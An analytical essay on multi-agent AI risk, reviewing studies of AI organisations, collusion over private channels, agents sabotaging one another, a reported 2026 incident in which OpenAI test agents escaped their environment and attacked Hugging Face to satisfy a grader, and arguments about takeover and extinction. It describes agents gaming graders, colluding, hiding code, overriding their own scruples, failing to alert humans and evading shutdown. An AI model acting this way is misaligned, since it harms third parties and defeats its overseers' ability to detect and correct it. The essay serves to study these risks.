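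Flint and colleagues say that this kind of bias does not directly correspond to misalignment with human values. Each agent's goal is to match its partner, which is harmless and belongs in the bottom left cell. The group's choice of word is a by-product that serves nobody's goal.

### Better business, worse ethics

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made the closest comparison of groups with individuals, in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. Their main tests used Claude Opus 4.1, a model that Anthropic trained to follow a published set of principles called Claude's constitution. They gave twelve tasks to single agents and to "AI organizations", teams whose members have different roles and work towards a common goal.

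In ten of the tasks, a consultancy advises a client who wants higher profits, lower costs or something similar. Each scenario draws on a real case in which a US federal agency took action against wrongdoing. Managers, specialists and interns email each other, and one agent writes the final proposal. A language model then grades the proposal for business value and, using a rubric adapted from the constitution, for ethics.

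The other two tasks are programming jobs, which a project manager splits among coding agents. One program has to choose 50 news articles that will get many views, from a collection in which false stories tend to get more. The other decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one. The ethics scores depend on the share of false articles chosen and the share of sepsis cases missed. The researchers ran each consulting task 15 times and each programming task 50 times.

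On average, the organisations scored higher on business and lower on ethics than single agents. Shen and colleagues describe one case in a blog post about the study. A bank wanted to earn more from consumer loans. The single agent refused to target the most profitable customers, which it called predatory lending, and proposed financial health programmes instead. It scored 0.1 out of 1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. The organisation proposed finding customers in low-income areas, offering them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing, and minimising attention from regulators. It scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

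Some of the difference comes from refusals, which earn a perfect ethics score. On the original scale from 1 to 7, single agents led by 2.92 points on ethics. Without the refusals they still led by 2.27, so refusals explain about a fifth of the gap. To check the automatic grader, the researchers had crowdworkers rate 74 proposals without knowing which kind of system wrote them. The crowdworkers were not ethicists and agreed only moderately with the grader about individual proposals, but they also scored the single agents higher, with an average of 0.72 against 0.38 for the organisations.

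The transcripts suggest how the gap arose. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, whereas those asked only for financial projections or web searches did their part without considering the whole plan. Some agents ignored emails from colleagues who objected, then stopped writing to them. In one run of the news task, a coding agent developed a fairly balanced way to rank articles, then approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation without pointing out the conflict.

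A crew member at the water utility could refuse to close the valves, but a refusal had less effect in these organisations because the other agents carried on. Suppose each agent refuses a harmful job half the time, and an organisation of eight stops only if all of them refuse. If they decide independently, that happens on average once in 256 jobs. Copies of one model would probably refuse together more often, but the job would still go ahead whenever any of them was willing to do it.

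Shen and colleagues then repeated the tests with Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model that Anthropic had evaluated specifically for safety as an agent. The table shows how much the organisations' average scores differed from those of single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
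| News articles | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.087 | +0.098 |
| Sepsis | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |

With the newer model, the ethics gap nearly closed in two settings. It didn't change in the third, where single agents and organisations became more ethical by the same amount. Anthropic's Sonnet 4 showed large gaps like those of Opus 4.1. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 showed no consistent gap because its single agents also gave unethical advice. Organisations of GPT-5 mini often failed to format their emails correctly. The effect is therefore real for some models but far from general. The choice of model made much more difference than the size and structure of the organisation, which the researchers varied across 90 designs.

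The results bear on the centre of the grid, where the group as a whole has a goal that conflicts with people's interests. No agent needed to wish borrowers or patients harm. But the aim of earning more came from the client, so the results also bear on the right-hand column, even if the client would have been horrified by the plan. The organisation pursued the client's aim, rather than a new one of its own, with fewer of the restraints that a single agent applied.

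An informal experiment in Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* supports the same conclusion. A simulated organisation of agents drifted into false beliefs about its own affairs, while a single agent in the same scenario did not. The blogger speculates that agents stick to their own accounts of events and that later agents rarely look beyond their job descriptions.

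### A private channel between two agents

Agents in an organisation may also form smaller groups with their own aims. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) looked for this in teams that had to divide up software jobs to maximise a joint score. They gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel in addition to the team's public one. These two had the same cooperative instructions as the other agents, and nothing in the prompt suggested colluding. The researchers tested 19 models and compared each team with one that had only the public channel.

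The researchers measured talk and actions separately. A language model rated the conversations for collusion from 0 to 5. For actions, the researchers calculated each agent's regret, meaning how much more it could have earned by choosing differently while the others' choices stayed the same. The pair had an advantage if its average regret was lower than that of its teammates.

With the private channel, the rating for talk rose by 0.51 on average (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). The pair's advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so there may have been no effect. The pair gained an advantage with 11 of the 19 models, about what chance would produce. GPT-4.1 mini showed a significant gain in a longer test of 50 runs, but the researchers had chosen it for that test because its first result was high.

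Even the agents' messages were often innocent. In one private message, which the researchers give as an example of the unprompted condition, an agent claims a job that suits its skills and suggests that it and the other agent avoid duplicating work. On the judge's scale, a score of 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. Nakamura and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having an extra channel to talk on.

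The abstract's claim that most models showed a propensity to collude is stronger than these results support. Großmann (2026) goes further in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, writing that private communication can lead agents to pursue conflicting goals and reduce the group's performance. He adds, though, that collusive talk does not always lead to collusive action. In the condition without prompting, the team's overall performance changed little.

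Explicit instructions had a clearer effect. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its own joint reward, its advantage rose in 15 of the 19 models, and its talk became clearly more collusive, also in 15. In those runs, the researchers supplied the conflicting goal. Without such instructions, the experiment gives no reliable sign that the pair acquired a goal against the rest of the team, so it does not fill any cell of the grid.

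### Shared resources and incompatible tasks

Agents that share a resource face the same problem as the ten firms that lower their common water table. Piatti and co-authors simulated such problems with language-model agents in 2024, and Carichon and colleagues cite their work for its use of negotiation between agents. Newer models may manage better, but this seems to depend a good deal on whether they have a way to reach an agreement.

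In one of Anthropic's experiments from August 2026, agents had to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity and had no other means of coordinating. They quickly set up programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. No agent had any use for a blocked queue, but each had an ordinary goal that conflicted with the others' interests once capacity ran short, so the experiment belongs in the middle cell of the left-hand column.

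In Anthropic's pricing game, being able to talk helped the seller agents at their customers' expense. With a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round, far sooner than the simple pricing programs in earlier research learned to collude. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny. The result is weak evidence of how the agents would behave with a broader aim than profit, such as running an honest shop.

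The harshest behaviour came from agents with incompatible orders. Anthropic asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and did not tell them about one another. Over four hours, they came to assume that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival processes, and disguised their own code as somebody else's. The agents were protecting their assigned work, though an administrator who found such code might well suspect malice. This case therefore also fits the middle cell on the left.

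Newer models usually ended their conflicts peacefully, though not simply because they were more capable. Across 120 runs per model, most conflicts between copies of Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 ended by force or never ended, while 98% of conflicts between copies of Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In many of the successful runs, the agents removed their malicious code, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a human to decide. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that it had "behaved badly with the cloaked daemon", meaning a hidden background program. Some Mythos agents locked the others out before making peace, so a stronger model can do more damage before the conflict ends.

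### Were the members well behaved to begin with?

Großmann uses the studies of conformity, organisations and private channels to argue that alignment does not carry over from individuals to groups. He concedes that the studies use different notions of alignment and that none establishes that the individual agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. Working in groups may therefore have exposed flaws that the agents already had.

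The results for Opus 4.5 partly support this explanation, since the improved model nearly removed the gap in two of the three settings. The results for Opus 4.1 count against it, because a single agent usually gave more ethical advice in response to the same request. So by the study's own standard, the model behaved better when it was given the whole problem.

But a member of an organisation doesn't get the same prompt as a single agent. It gets a role, a narrow task and a stream of emails. Shen and colleagues tried to allow for this by giving the single agent a list of the roles and asking it to simulate a discussion between consultants. They could go further by giving one agent only the narrow task, with no colleagues. If an agent that produces financial projections for a loan ignores the borrowers just as readily when it works alone, the cause is how the work was divided, not the influence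 of the group. The plan would be just as bad either way, but the cause affects how a bank that uses the organisation could fix it. Rewriting the instructions for each role might be enough if the division of work is the cause, but if the group's influence is the cause, the bank would have to change how agents respond to one another.

Another limitation is that the stakes were simulated, so no bank made the loans and no patient went untreated. An agent that recognises a test may behave better than usual, or worse because it knows nobody will get hurt. Nakamura and colleagues tried to make their tasks realistic but did not measure whether the models recognised them as tests. In the organisations study, the researchers also designed the programming tasks so that no solution could achieve the best score on both money and ethics. The results therefore don't show how often real organisations of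 agents would behave this way.

### Groups that did better than their members

Conformity can also make a group more reliable, because it preserves a good consensus as well as a bad one. In the example with β = 2 and the weak leaning, an agent that sees an evenly divided group picks A 60% of the time. Once the group has settled on A, about 99% of its members support it. If A is the right answer, agents that follow the majority do much better together than apart, and a few that go wrong soon return to A.

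Discussion can help too. Flint and colleagues cite earlier research in which pairs of agents that debated a question gave substantially more accurate and truthful answers. A group can apparently correct scattered lies better than coordinated ones. In some of Nakamura and colleagues' tests, hostile agents each spread a false claim about a different teammate, and belief in these claims often stayed low where honest agents could easily check them with one another. When several hostile agents instead repeated the same claim about one teammate, belief in it generally grew with the number of agents repeating it.

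The AI organisations did produce a few good compromises on the loan and sepsis tasks, combining a high ethics score with a moderate business score. A real client might prefer these to a refusal. Because the organisations explored more approaches, they found some of the better solutions as well as the worst ones. Somebody would still have to choose between the solutions, and a manager who looked only at profit would choose badly.

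Groups often fail, however, when one member has important information that the others lack. Anthropic gave four agents shared evidence that supported the wrong choice, and gave individual agents additional facts that pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. For most models, groups chose correctly in only 17% to 36% of cases, though groups of Mythos 5 did so in about 85%. At the water utility, the repairs system might be the only one with the information that a pipe is cracked, and the other four could outvote it in good faith.

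Groups have a clearer advantage in searches that they can divide up. Anthropic set 45 agents to look for security flaws and let them share findings on a forum. Those running on Mythos Preview found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for agents that worked separately. This comparison overstates the group's advantage, because the group processed about four times as much text and could search more of the code. In the parts that both methods searched, they found flaws at a similar rate for the amount of text processed. But only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so the group mostly found flaws that the separate agents had missed. The group also built its own tools, and its members came to specialise in different kinds of flaw. Anthropic ran the search to study how agents cooperate, but an intruder could use the same list of flaws to break in.

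## What the agents in the Hugging Face incident wanted

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Unlike the experiments on groups of agents, the incident caused real harm and was not set up to study how groups behave. The agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, which gives unusually direct evidence of their aims.

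OpenAI investigated the incident, as did three outside researchers, two from the evaluator METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research. Both teams published their findings on 26 August. They agree on most of the events but differ somewhat on what the agents wanted.

### How many agents took part

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone on a difficult test of hacking skill. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of these agents contacted one another. In less than a week they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of those involved ran on a single research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

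*Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack* (Leech and Fraser, 2026) gives a lower figure of 533 attackers, which seems to be a misreading. In the investigators' report, 533 is the number of agents that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90% of them quickly joined the attack, which makes at least 480 attackers. The rest of the 700 must have made contact later.

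The 1,200 were far from a random sample of OpenAI's agents. According to OpenAI's technical report, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Task for task, an unsolved one was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other:

(93 / 198) ÷ (7 / 700) ≈ 47

Many of these tasks were probably impossible because the agent could not get the answer through the flaw it had to use. So the record mostly shows what agents do when they are stuck and keep going.

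### Answers or grades

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of the main reasons for the attack was that agents tried to cheat by looking up solutions. Wijk and colleagues think most of the attackers cared more about learning how the test would grade them than about finding solutions.

Their main evidence is that, days before the attack, the agents could already work out the correct answer to any task. But the agents had read a paper about the test that led them to believe the grader would also check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack didn't improve the agents' scores.

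The AI analysis that the investigators used looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared computing resources or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
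| A chance to get their own task reset | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The analysis also assigned each agent a main motive. About 60 were labelled as mainly interested in the grader, and about 30 in solutions or records. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels closely, and they say the two motives were often hard to separate. For example, an agent might want the record of an earlier attempt for the solution in it, or for what it revealed about grading.

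The two accounts are closer than they first appear. OpenAI also reports that many agents kept attacking days after they had found the answer, because of what they believed about the grader. A journalist at Platformer had believed since the first reports that the agents wanted the answer key, but corrected this after reading the investigation.

Either way, the agents were score-seeking, meaning they pursued a high mark from whatever graded the task rather than the task's purpose. But the two versions of this goal would lead to different behaviour. An agent that only wants the answer should stop once it finds it, whereas one that wants to satisfy a grader also has a reason to care about anything else the grader might look at, including the record of its own conduct. The agents got the answer early and carried on for days, which is good evidence for the investigators' reading that they wanted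 to satisfy a grader.

What the agents wrote may not fully explain what they did. Their reasoning was probably fairly candid, though, since they worked hard to make their actions look legitimate to the grader but showed no interest in disguising their reasoning.

### Access and help for other agents

Leech and Fraser describe two thirds of the attackers as motivated by "power-seeking", on the basis of the 66 agents that wanted computing resources or login details. The table doesn't support such a strong claim. Since 97 of the 100 wanted something from the grader, at least 63 of the 66 did too:

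97 + 66 − 100 = 63

Most of these agents probably sought access as a means to another goal. At most about ten of the 100 mainly wanted something other than the grader, solutions or records.

OpenAI reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access and information that might be useful to the group. One wrote that the task was originally a hacking challenge but "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". It is hard to tell whether such an agent valued access for its own sake, for the group's sake, or because it vaguely expected the access to be useful.

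Helping other agents sometimes meant risking one's own success. Several of the group's projects needed a volunteer to try something that could ruin its own attempt at the test, and only the others would learn from the result. Coordinators mostly looked for agents that had little computing budget left. One agent that still had a very large budget hesitated, then agreed after others urged it on, and wrote: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

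In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, an interview with Cotra, the host mentions a dispute over whether these were real sacrifices. Many of the volunteers believed the grader would fail them whatever they did, because they had already seen the answer in a way the test didn't allow. If so, they gave up very little. The host also reports the objection that such language makes the agents sound too human.

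We can still learn something from the volunteers' behaviour, as an invented example shows. Suppose an agent thinks it has a 2% chance of passing, and that a risky experiment would end that chance but raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. On average, the group would lose 0.02 passes and gain 3. An agent that cares only about its own score should refuse, however small the loss, while one that cares about the group's total should agree. In the incident, agents did both. The one that first proposed one kind of experiment later planned a riskier version, estimated the danger to its own result and withdrew shortly before it finished.

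Some of those that agreed may have acted out of obedience rather than altruism. One volunteer wrote that "we should obey collective". OpenAI had trained the research model to work with other agents and to persist at long tasks, and OpenAI believes the unauthorised contact grew out of this training. An agent that has learned to accept assignments from a coordinator may also accept one from a stranger.

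### Limits the agents recognised

The agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. The investigators checked this in only 10 to 30 of their roughly 1,300 transcripts, so the exact share is unknown. In that sample, they found no agent that concluded the attack was intended as part of the test. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope, then gave its reasons for continuing: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

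Few agents clearly refused. Wijk and colleagues describe one that called the activity malicious and stayed out of it, and OpenAI quotes others that withdrew. Leech and Fraser put the number at around 50, or 10%, but they appear to have subtracted the 90% that joined from the total of 533. Some of the remaining agents may have been busy with something else.

Scruples more often changed what an agent did within the attack. One agent decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, which it considered a huge ethical risk, but kept using the access it had. Another proposed to the group emailing a real person to ask for data, but dropped the idea when a third agent vetoed it as manipulation. A fourth paused because it thought the next step would be unauthorised, until another agent sent a message telling it to go ahead and giving it six minutes.

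None of the agents is known to have warned a person. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six that considered it. According to the AI analysis, some thought it wasn't their job, some saw no easy way to do it, and some reported problems to the other agents instead.

If each of 1,200 agents independently had a 1% chance of raising the alarm, the chance that none would do so was 0.99¹²⁰⁰, or about six in a million. So either almost every agent had a far smaller chance than that, or whatever stopped one of them also stopped the others. Both are plausible when nearly all of them run on the same model. Drexler's plan for systems to check one another is weaker for this reason when the systems are copies.

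### Did the group have a goal?

The agents did harm because it seemed useful for passing a test. Neither report describes an agent that wanted to hurt Hugging Face or its users, and some agents limited the damage.

The Hugging Face incident is a clear case of individual agents having a goal that conflicts with people's interests. Each agent's goal was narrow and would have been harmless in most settings. An agent that wants a high mark may do the work if the task has a fair solution.

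It is harder to say whether the group as a whole had such a goal, but it was certainly organised. One coordinator gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. This coordinator had taken over the notes of an earlier agent that had the same task and less budget left, so the search for a way to satisfy the grader could outlast the agents that began it. When the attack began to look promising, participation rose from about 20% of the agents in contact to over 90%.

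Agents that share an aim don't necessarily have a group goal, because they can still fail to act as one. But this group mostly avoided the problem faced by the ten firms drawing on one water source. Knowledge about the grader would help every agent, including those that took no risks to get it, so a purely self-interested agent would have let the others get it. Wijk and colleagues saw no free-riding of this kind. For several days, one could have predicted much of what the agents did by treating the group as a single agent that wanted its members to pass.

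It would also have made mistakes. Agents overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to pause, and OpenAI says the swarm "was not a perfectly coherent intelligence". However, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in the newsletter Import AI (2026) that the agents could "alter their own goals through collective bootstrapping". OpenAI's finding that agents took on goals from one another partly supports this. Still, most of them wanted something from the attack that was close to what they had wanted when they first got stuck. Score-seeking looks like a group goal here that largely came from the members.

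The people in charge did not want to attack anyone, but they chose the test, trained the research model to persist and cooperate, and ran it with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products have. An internal team had also noticed an agent in unauthorised contact with others in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not learn how significant this was. Leech and Fraser complain that neither report examines whether OpenAI was negligent.

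### How far the evidence goes

Nearly all of these agents ran on one general model and chose their roles as they went along, so they were not the specialists that the doubt about motives assumes. A network of a specialised translator, scheduler and purchaser would lack many of these agents' abilities and might never have formed a plan. The conditions were also unusual. In a later OpenAI test, the model's tendency to attack outside systems fell more than a hundredfold when it ran with the software and instructions used for ChatGPT.

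The outside inquiry's three members had six days at OpenAI, which set the dates and questions they could cover and could remove confidential details from their report. They could not run the research model, so they could not test whether it would have behaved differently with solvable tasks or when working alone. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read the transcripts. Sol made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. A great deal of material supports the broad pattern, but the percentages for motives are rough.

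Shortly after the report came out, Cotra wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She was comparing how many agents cooperated, how ambitious their aims were and how willing they were to deceive. She fears that agents could set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, recruit newer models into it and gradually gain control of how the company develops AI. By then, governments and armies may depend on those systems. She expected agents to be capable of setting up such an operation within about six months.

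One reader asked how a takeover would work, since most of the means people usually imagine, such as a sudden robot coup, seemed unlikely to exist that soon. Another pointed out that the six months referred only to the hidden operation. A third doubted that the agents had gone rogue, and suggested that they were trying very hard to complete a task and found communication and concealment useful.

"Halfway" is an impression, and no scale exists to check it against. The incident shows that a large group of agents will cooperate in serious wrongdoing under some conditions. It is much weaker evidence about whether they would pursue an aim that required control over people. Cotra herself notes that these agents did not try very hard to hide from humans.

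But a narrow aim can also become dangerous if it appears in many agents at once. Anderson warns of "sudden turns" by large groups of agents that have no harmful goal in most settings. The trigger could be a message that spreads between agents or something in an environment they share. Suppose a model seeks forbidden help only when its task is impossible. A safety test with only solvable tasks would not reveal this behaviour, however long the test was. Once the model was widely used, many agents could get stuck on impossible tasks at the same time, and each would have a reason to look for the others.

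## What a motive adds to the danger

The attack on Hugging Face did real damage, but nothing close to a threat to humanity. A sceptic can accept that a network may have a goal none of its members has, and that some harm serves no goal, and still expect the harm to stay limited, because people usually notice when something is going badly wrong and stop it. To kill everyone or permanently take control away from people, a process would have to survive their attempts to stop it. That seems to require continuing when people intervene, hiding what it is doing and changing its methods, which is how we would expect something with a motive to behave.

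### Checkpoints on the way to extinction

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, accept that a superintelligent AI could cause human extinction but consider it extremely unlikely. When one species has wiped out another, they write, it has done so by competing for resources, by hunting or by changing the environment. They argue that AI does none of these to humans at present, and that people would have several chances to intervene before it could. They call these chances checkpoints:

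- **Supply chains:** AI systems depend on people for energy, chips and repairs. People would become superfluous only if mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories and data centres all ran without them, and each major step towards that is a checkpoint.
- **Weapons:** AI can't physically hunt people. It would need autonomous control of weapons of mass destruction, and governments would have to build such weapons first.
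- **Environment:** AI could use far more energy only if people expanded its infrastructure, since "data centers do not build themselves".

An AI system might persuade people to do these things for it. Richards and colleagues would counter this the way we counter phishing, with training and software that help people recognise manipulation.

This is a good argument against a sudden takeover in a world where people still do most of the physical work, but part of it depends on AI having goals. Richards and colleagues expect a superintelligence to recognise that it needs people and so to preserve them. A process without foresight would not do this, so in this respect a network with a goal might be safer than one without. For example, the loop at the invented water utility, which drew 5% more water each month, would empty the village's wells even if the utility's only repair crew lived in the village.

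The checkpoints also protect people only if somebody uses them. A mine owner who replaces the last human drivers is likely to see it as a way to cut costs rather than a step towards extinction, and competitors may already have done the same. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, finds that the checkpoint argument gives no compelling reason to discount the risk.

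In their essay, Richards and colleagues use the Late Devonian extinction to show that the more intelligent species doesn't always win, but the example also shows that extinction doesn't require a motive. Plants spread rapidly and changed the atmosphere, which probably helped cause the loss of three quarters of all species. However, the plants had a very long time and no opponents who understood what was happening.

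### How long a harmful process lasts

A simple model makes the sceptic's objection more exact. Suppose that people stop a harmful process with chance c each month. The probability that it is still running after n months is

(1 − c)ⁿ

If a process has a 50% chance of being stopped each month, it has a 1.6% chance of lasting six months. If it resists and the monthly chance of being stopped falls to 5%, its chance of lasting six months rises to 74%.

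To stop something, people have to notice it, decide to act and succeed, so c is a product of three chances:

c = P(people notice) × P(they act, once they have noticed) × P(the action works)

The table gives invented figures for three kinds of process.

| Process | People notice | They act | The action works | c, rounded | Still running after six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not resist | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.6% |
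| Hides and adapts | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 74% |
| Does not resist, but people depend on it | 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 53% |

Concealment lowers the first chance, because people can't stop what they haven't found. Adaptation and persistence lower the third, because a measure that worked last month may fail this month, and an action works only if the process stays stopped. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with technological risks, gives an example in ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026). An AI system could arrange to run on a cloud provider's computers, where its developer could no longer switch it off. It might pay for them itself, or the people paying might not know it was there.

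The process in the bottom row doesn't hide or resist. The water utility's managers might know about the dry wells and be able to close the farm channel in an hour, but hesitate because the farms would lose their harvest. The figure for this process, 53%, is much closer to the figure for the process that resists than to the one in the top row.

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) say this kind of dependence is already growing. Their study, *Load-Bearing*, examines AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids, transport and communications. They expect AI to displace workers gradually, leaving people fewer opportunities to intervene in real time or reverse course. They recommend acting now because fixing problems may become prohibitively expensive later.

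Rivalry has a similar effect. Each of ten firms sharing a water source may know that the water table is falling and still wait for the others to stop first. Speed, by contrast, can lower all three chances at once. If a process does its damage in an afternoon, a response that takes people a month will come too late to prevent it.

These figures are only illustrative. To estimate real ones, researchers would need start and end dates for many harmful automated processes, including those still running, and information on whether each one resisted and how much people relied on it. A first estimate of c would be the number of processes that people stopped, divided by the total number of months that all of them ran. If 30 processes ran for a total of 200 months and people stopped 24 of them, c would be about 0.12. This would probably be too high, because the records would leave out processes that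 nobody noticed. There are also few cases of AI systems that resisted. Testers could add some by hiding an agent in a company's network, with management's permission, and timing how long staff take to find and remove it.

The model assumes that c stays constant, which matters a great deal over longer periods. Even at 0.05, only about 0.2% of processes would still be running after ten years, so steady resistance produces a long disaster but almost never a permanent one. A process has a real chance of lasting forever only if c keeps falling. If c starts at 0.1 and halves every year, the chance that nobody ever stops the process is about 8%.

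A system with a motive has a reason to lower c, for instance by copying itself or weakening the people who oversee it. But c can also fall without that effort, such as when engineers who can run the pumps by hand retire and nobody replaces them.

### Carlsmith's three conditions

Some researchers who worry about AI agree with the sceptic that a motive matters a great deal. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, concentrates on systems that meet three conditions:

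- **Advanced capability:** the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion.
- **Agentic planning:** it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness:** its model is good enough to represent fairly accurately what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people. It could work out, for example, what would happen if it tried to stop them from turning it off.

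A thermostat doesn't plan, and AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, plans with a model that covers only the game. Only a system that meets the second and third conditions can predict that power would help it and act on that prediction.

A network of specialised systems, such as a translator, a scheduler and a purchaser, might meet all three conditions even if each system alone meets none of them. Carlsmith allows the advanced capability to come from many smaller systems working together, and a planner to consist of many interacting systems that don't plan individually.

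Carlsmith compares such systems with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't "*trying* to not get cleaned up". He argues that an AI system that doesn't seek power can do a lot of harm, but only as much as its existing power allows, and that it won't try to keep that power when people intervene. He therefore finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice and correct the problem before it threatened humanity's future. In the model's terms, he expects c to stay high unless something is working against it.

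The lack of a motive is less reassuring if people have already given the system a lot of power. A network that runs a country's electricity, water and payments could do enormous damage without seeking more. The people who depend on it may also resist switching it off, even though the network itself won't.

Other cases fall between contamination and a scheming machine. Carlsmith himself mentions pathogens and computer viruses, and describes an experiment in which the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to limit how fast simulated organisms multiplied. Ofria tested each mutant in isolation and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and "play dead" during it. When he made the test harder to recognise, they evolved to do the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time, so some slipped through.

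None of these organisms wanted to deceive Ofria. Selection alone produced both concealment and adaptation, and something similar could happen in AI development. Carlsmith warns that a model penalised for lying may learn to avoid only the lies its developers can detect. But selection works by eliminating failures, and Ofria must have deleted many organisms before the survivors could fool him. A system that plans and understands its situation could start hiding before its first test. This foresight is probably the most important thing a motive adds, and it makes early experience a poor guide. Carlsmith expects more capable systems to give fewer warnings, even if nobody has made them safer, because they can better predict what people will catch. An estimate of c from weak systems could then be far too high for strong ones.

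In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, an essay with Nobel Suhendra, Archer (2026) doubts that language models have plans of their own. The essay describes them as "plot extenders", which continue the story in the preceding text but can't step back and ask whether it makes sense. It treats the Hugging Face attack as an example of this limit, not as evidence of rogue AI. Even if that is right, it offers limited comfort, because an agent that can't question a plan may be more likely to persist with it when people start to get hurt.

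Other accounts of catastrophe don't require the second and third conditions. People could supply the planning and awareness instead, as a head of state could with obedient robot soldiers. Such a catastrophe could come sooner than the one Carlsmith describes, because it requires less of the AI. But human plotters have to communicate with one another and with their machines, which may expose them, and each can direct only a limited number of systems. In the production web and gradual disempowerment scenarios, nobody has to plan the outcome.

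Carlsmith says he is examining only one version of the worry. In April 2021, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%. He uses "existential catastrophe" to mean roughly an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be, which could happen even if nobody died.

### Extinction, lasting loss of control and recoverable disasters

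How much a motive matters depends on the outcome. Large disasters from which people recover can happen without one, although people with motives certainly cause some of them. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) argues that when narrow AI systems go wrong, the dangerous results stay within particular domains and are "limited in scope", even when they are dire. But a narrow product can cause trouble in many domains if they all rely on it. In 2024, as ABC News recalls, a faulty software update from a single cybersecurity firm grounded flights and disrupted banks, hospitals and government offices around the world. Nobody intended the disruption, and the software had no goal that the disruption served.

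Brookings is still right that the damage had a limit. The firm and its customers wanted the same thing, and the faulty software did nothing to stop them repairing it. Some accidents could be much worse. Richards and colleagues accept that flawed and not very intelligent AI could lead to millions of deaths, for example if governments built it into nuclear weapons systems. The survivors might take generations to rebuild, but no opponent would be working to stop them.

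A motive makes lasting loss of control more likely, but it is not necessary. People lose control for good when the chance of correction keeps falling, and a capable system that wants to stay in operation has a strong reason to lower it. Carlsmith imagines a system that has made so many backup copies of itself that people could destroy them all only by shutting down the internet or every existing computer, and might prefer to share power with it instead. Without a motive, dependence or rivalry would have to lower the chance of correction for years, with nobody able or willing to reverse the trend. That is possible, but it is slower and gives people more time to change course. The motive could also belong to a company or government that profits from the arrangement, which may defend it as stubbornly as an AI would.

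Extinction is the hardest outcome to reach without a motive, because it requires everyone to die. If a disaster killed 99.99% of eight billion people, 800,000 would still be alive. Many of them would probably live in remote places, and nothing would direct a process unrelated to people towards them. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research institute RAND Corporation, similarly argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that wiping out humanity would be harder than many people believe.

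Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that killing a population is easy for anyone who already controls it, as past genocides show. Once people had lost control, they would probably not regain it, so an AI would have billions of years to carry out its plans. This is a strong reply, but it assumes that people have already lost control and that the AI has a plan that requires their deaths.

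Extinction through AI probably doesn't strictly require a motive, since a change that made the whole planet uninhabitable would reach the survivors too. But such a change would have to continue while people still had every reason to stop it. A system with a goal that survivors could threaten would have a reason to find them. A motive therefore makes extinction much more likely, perhaps by more than it does for either of the other outcomes.

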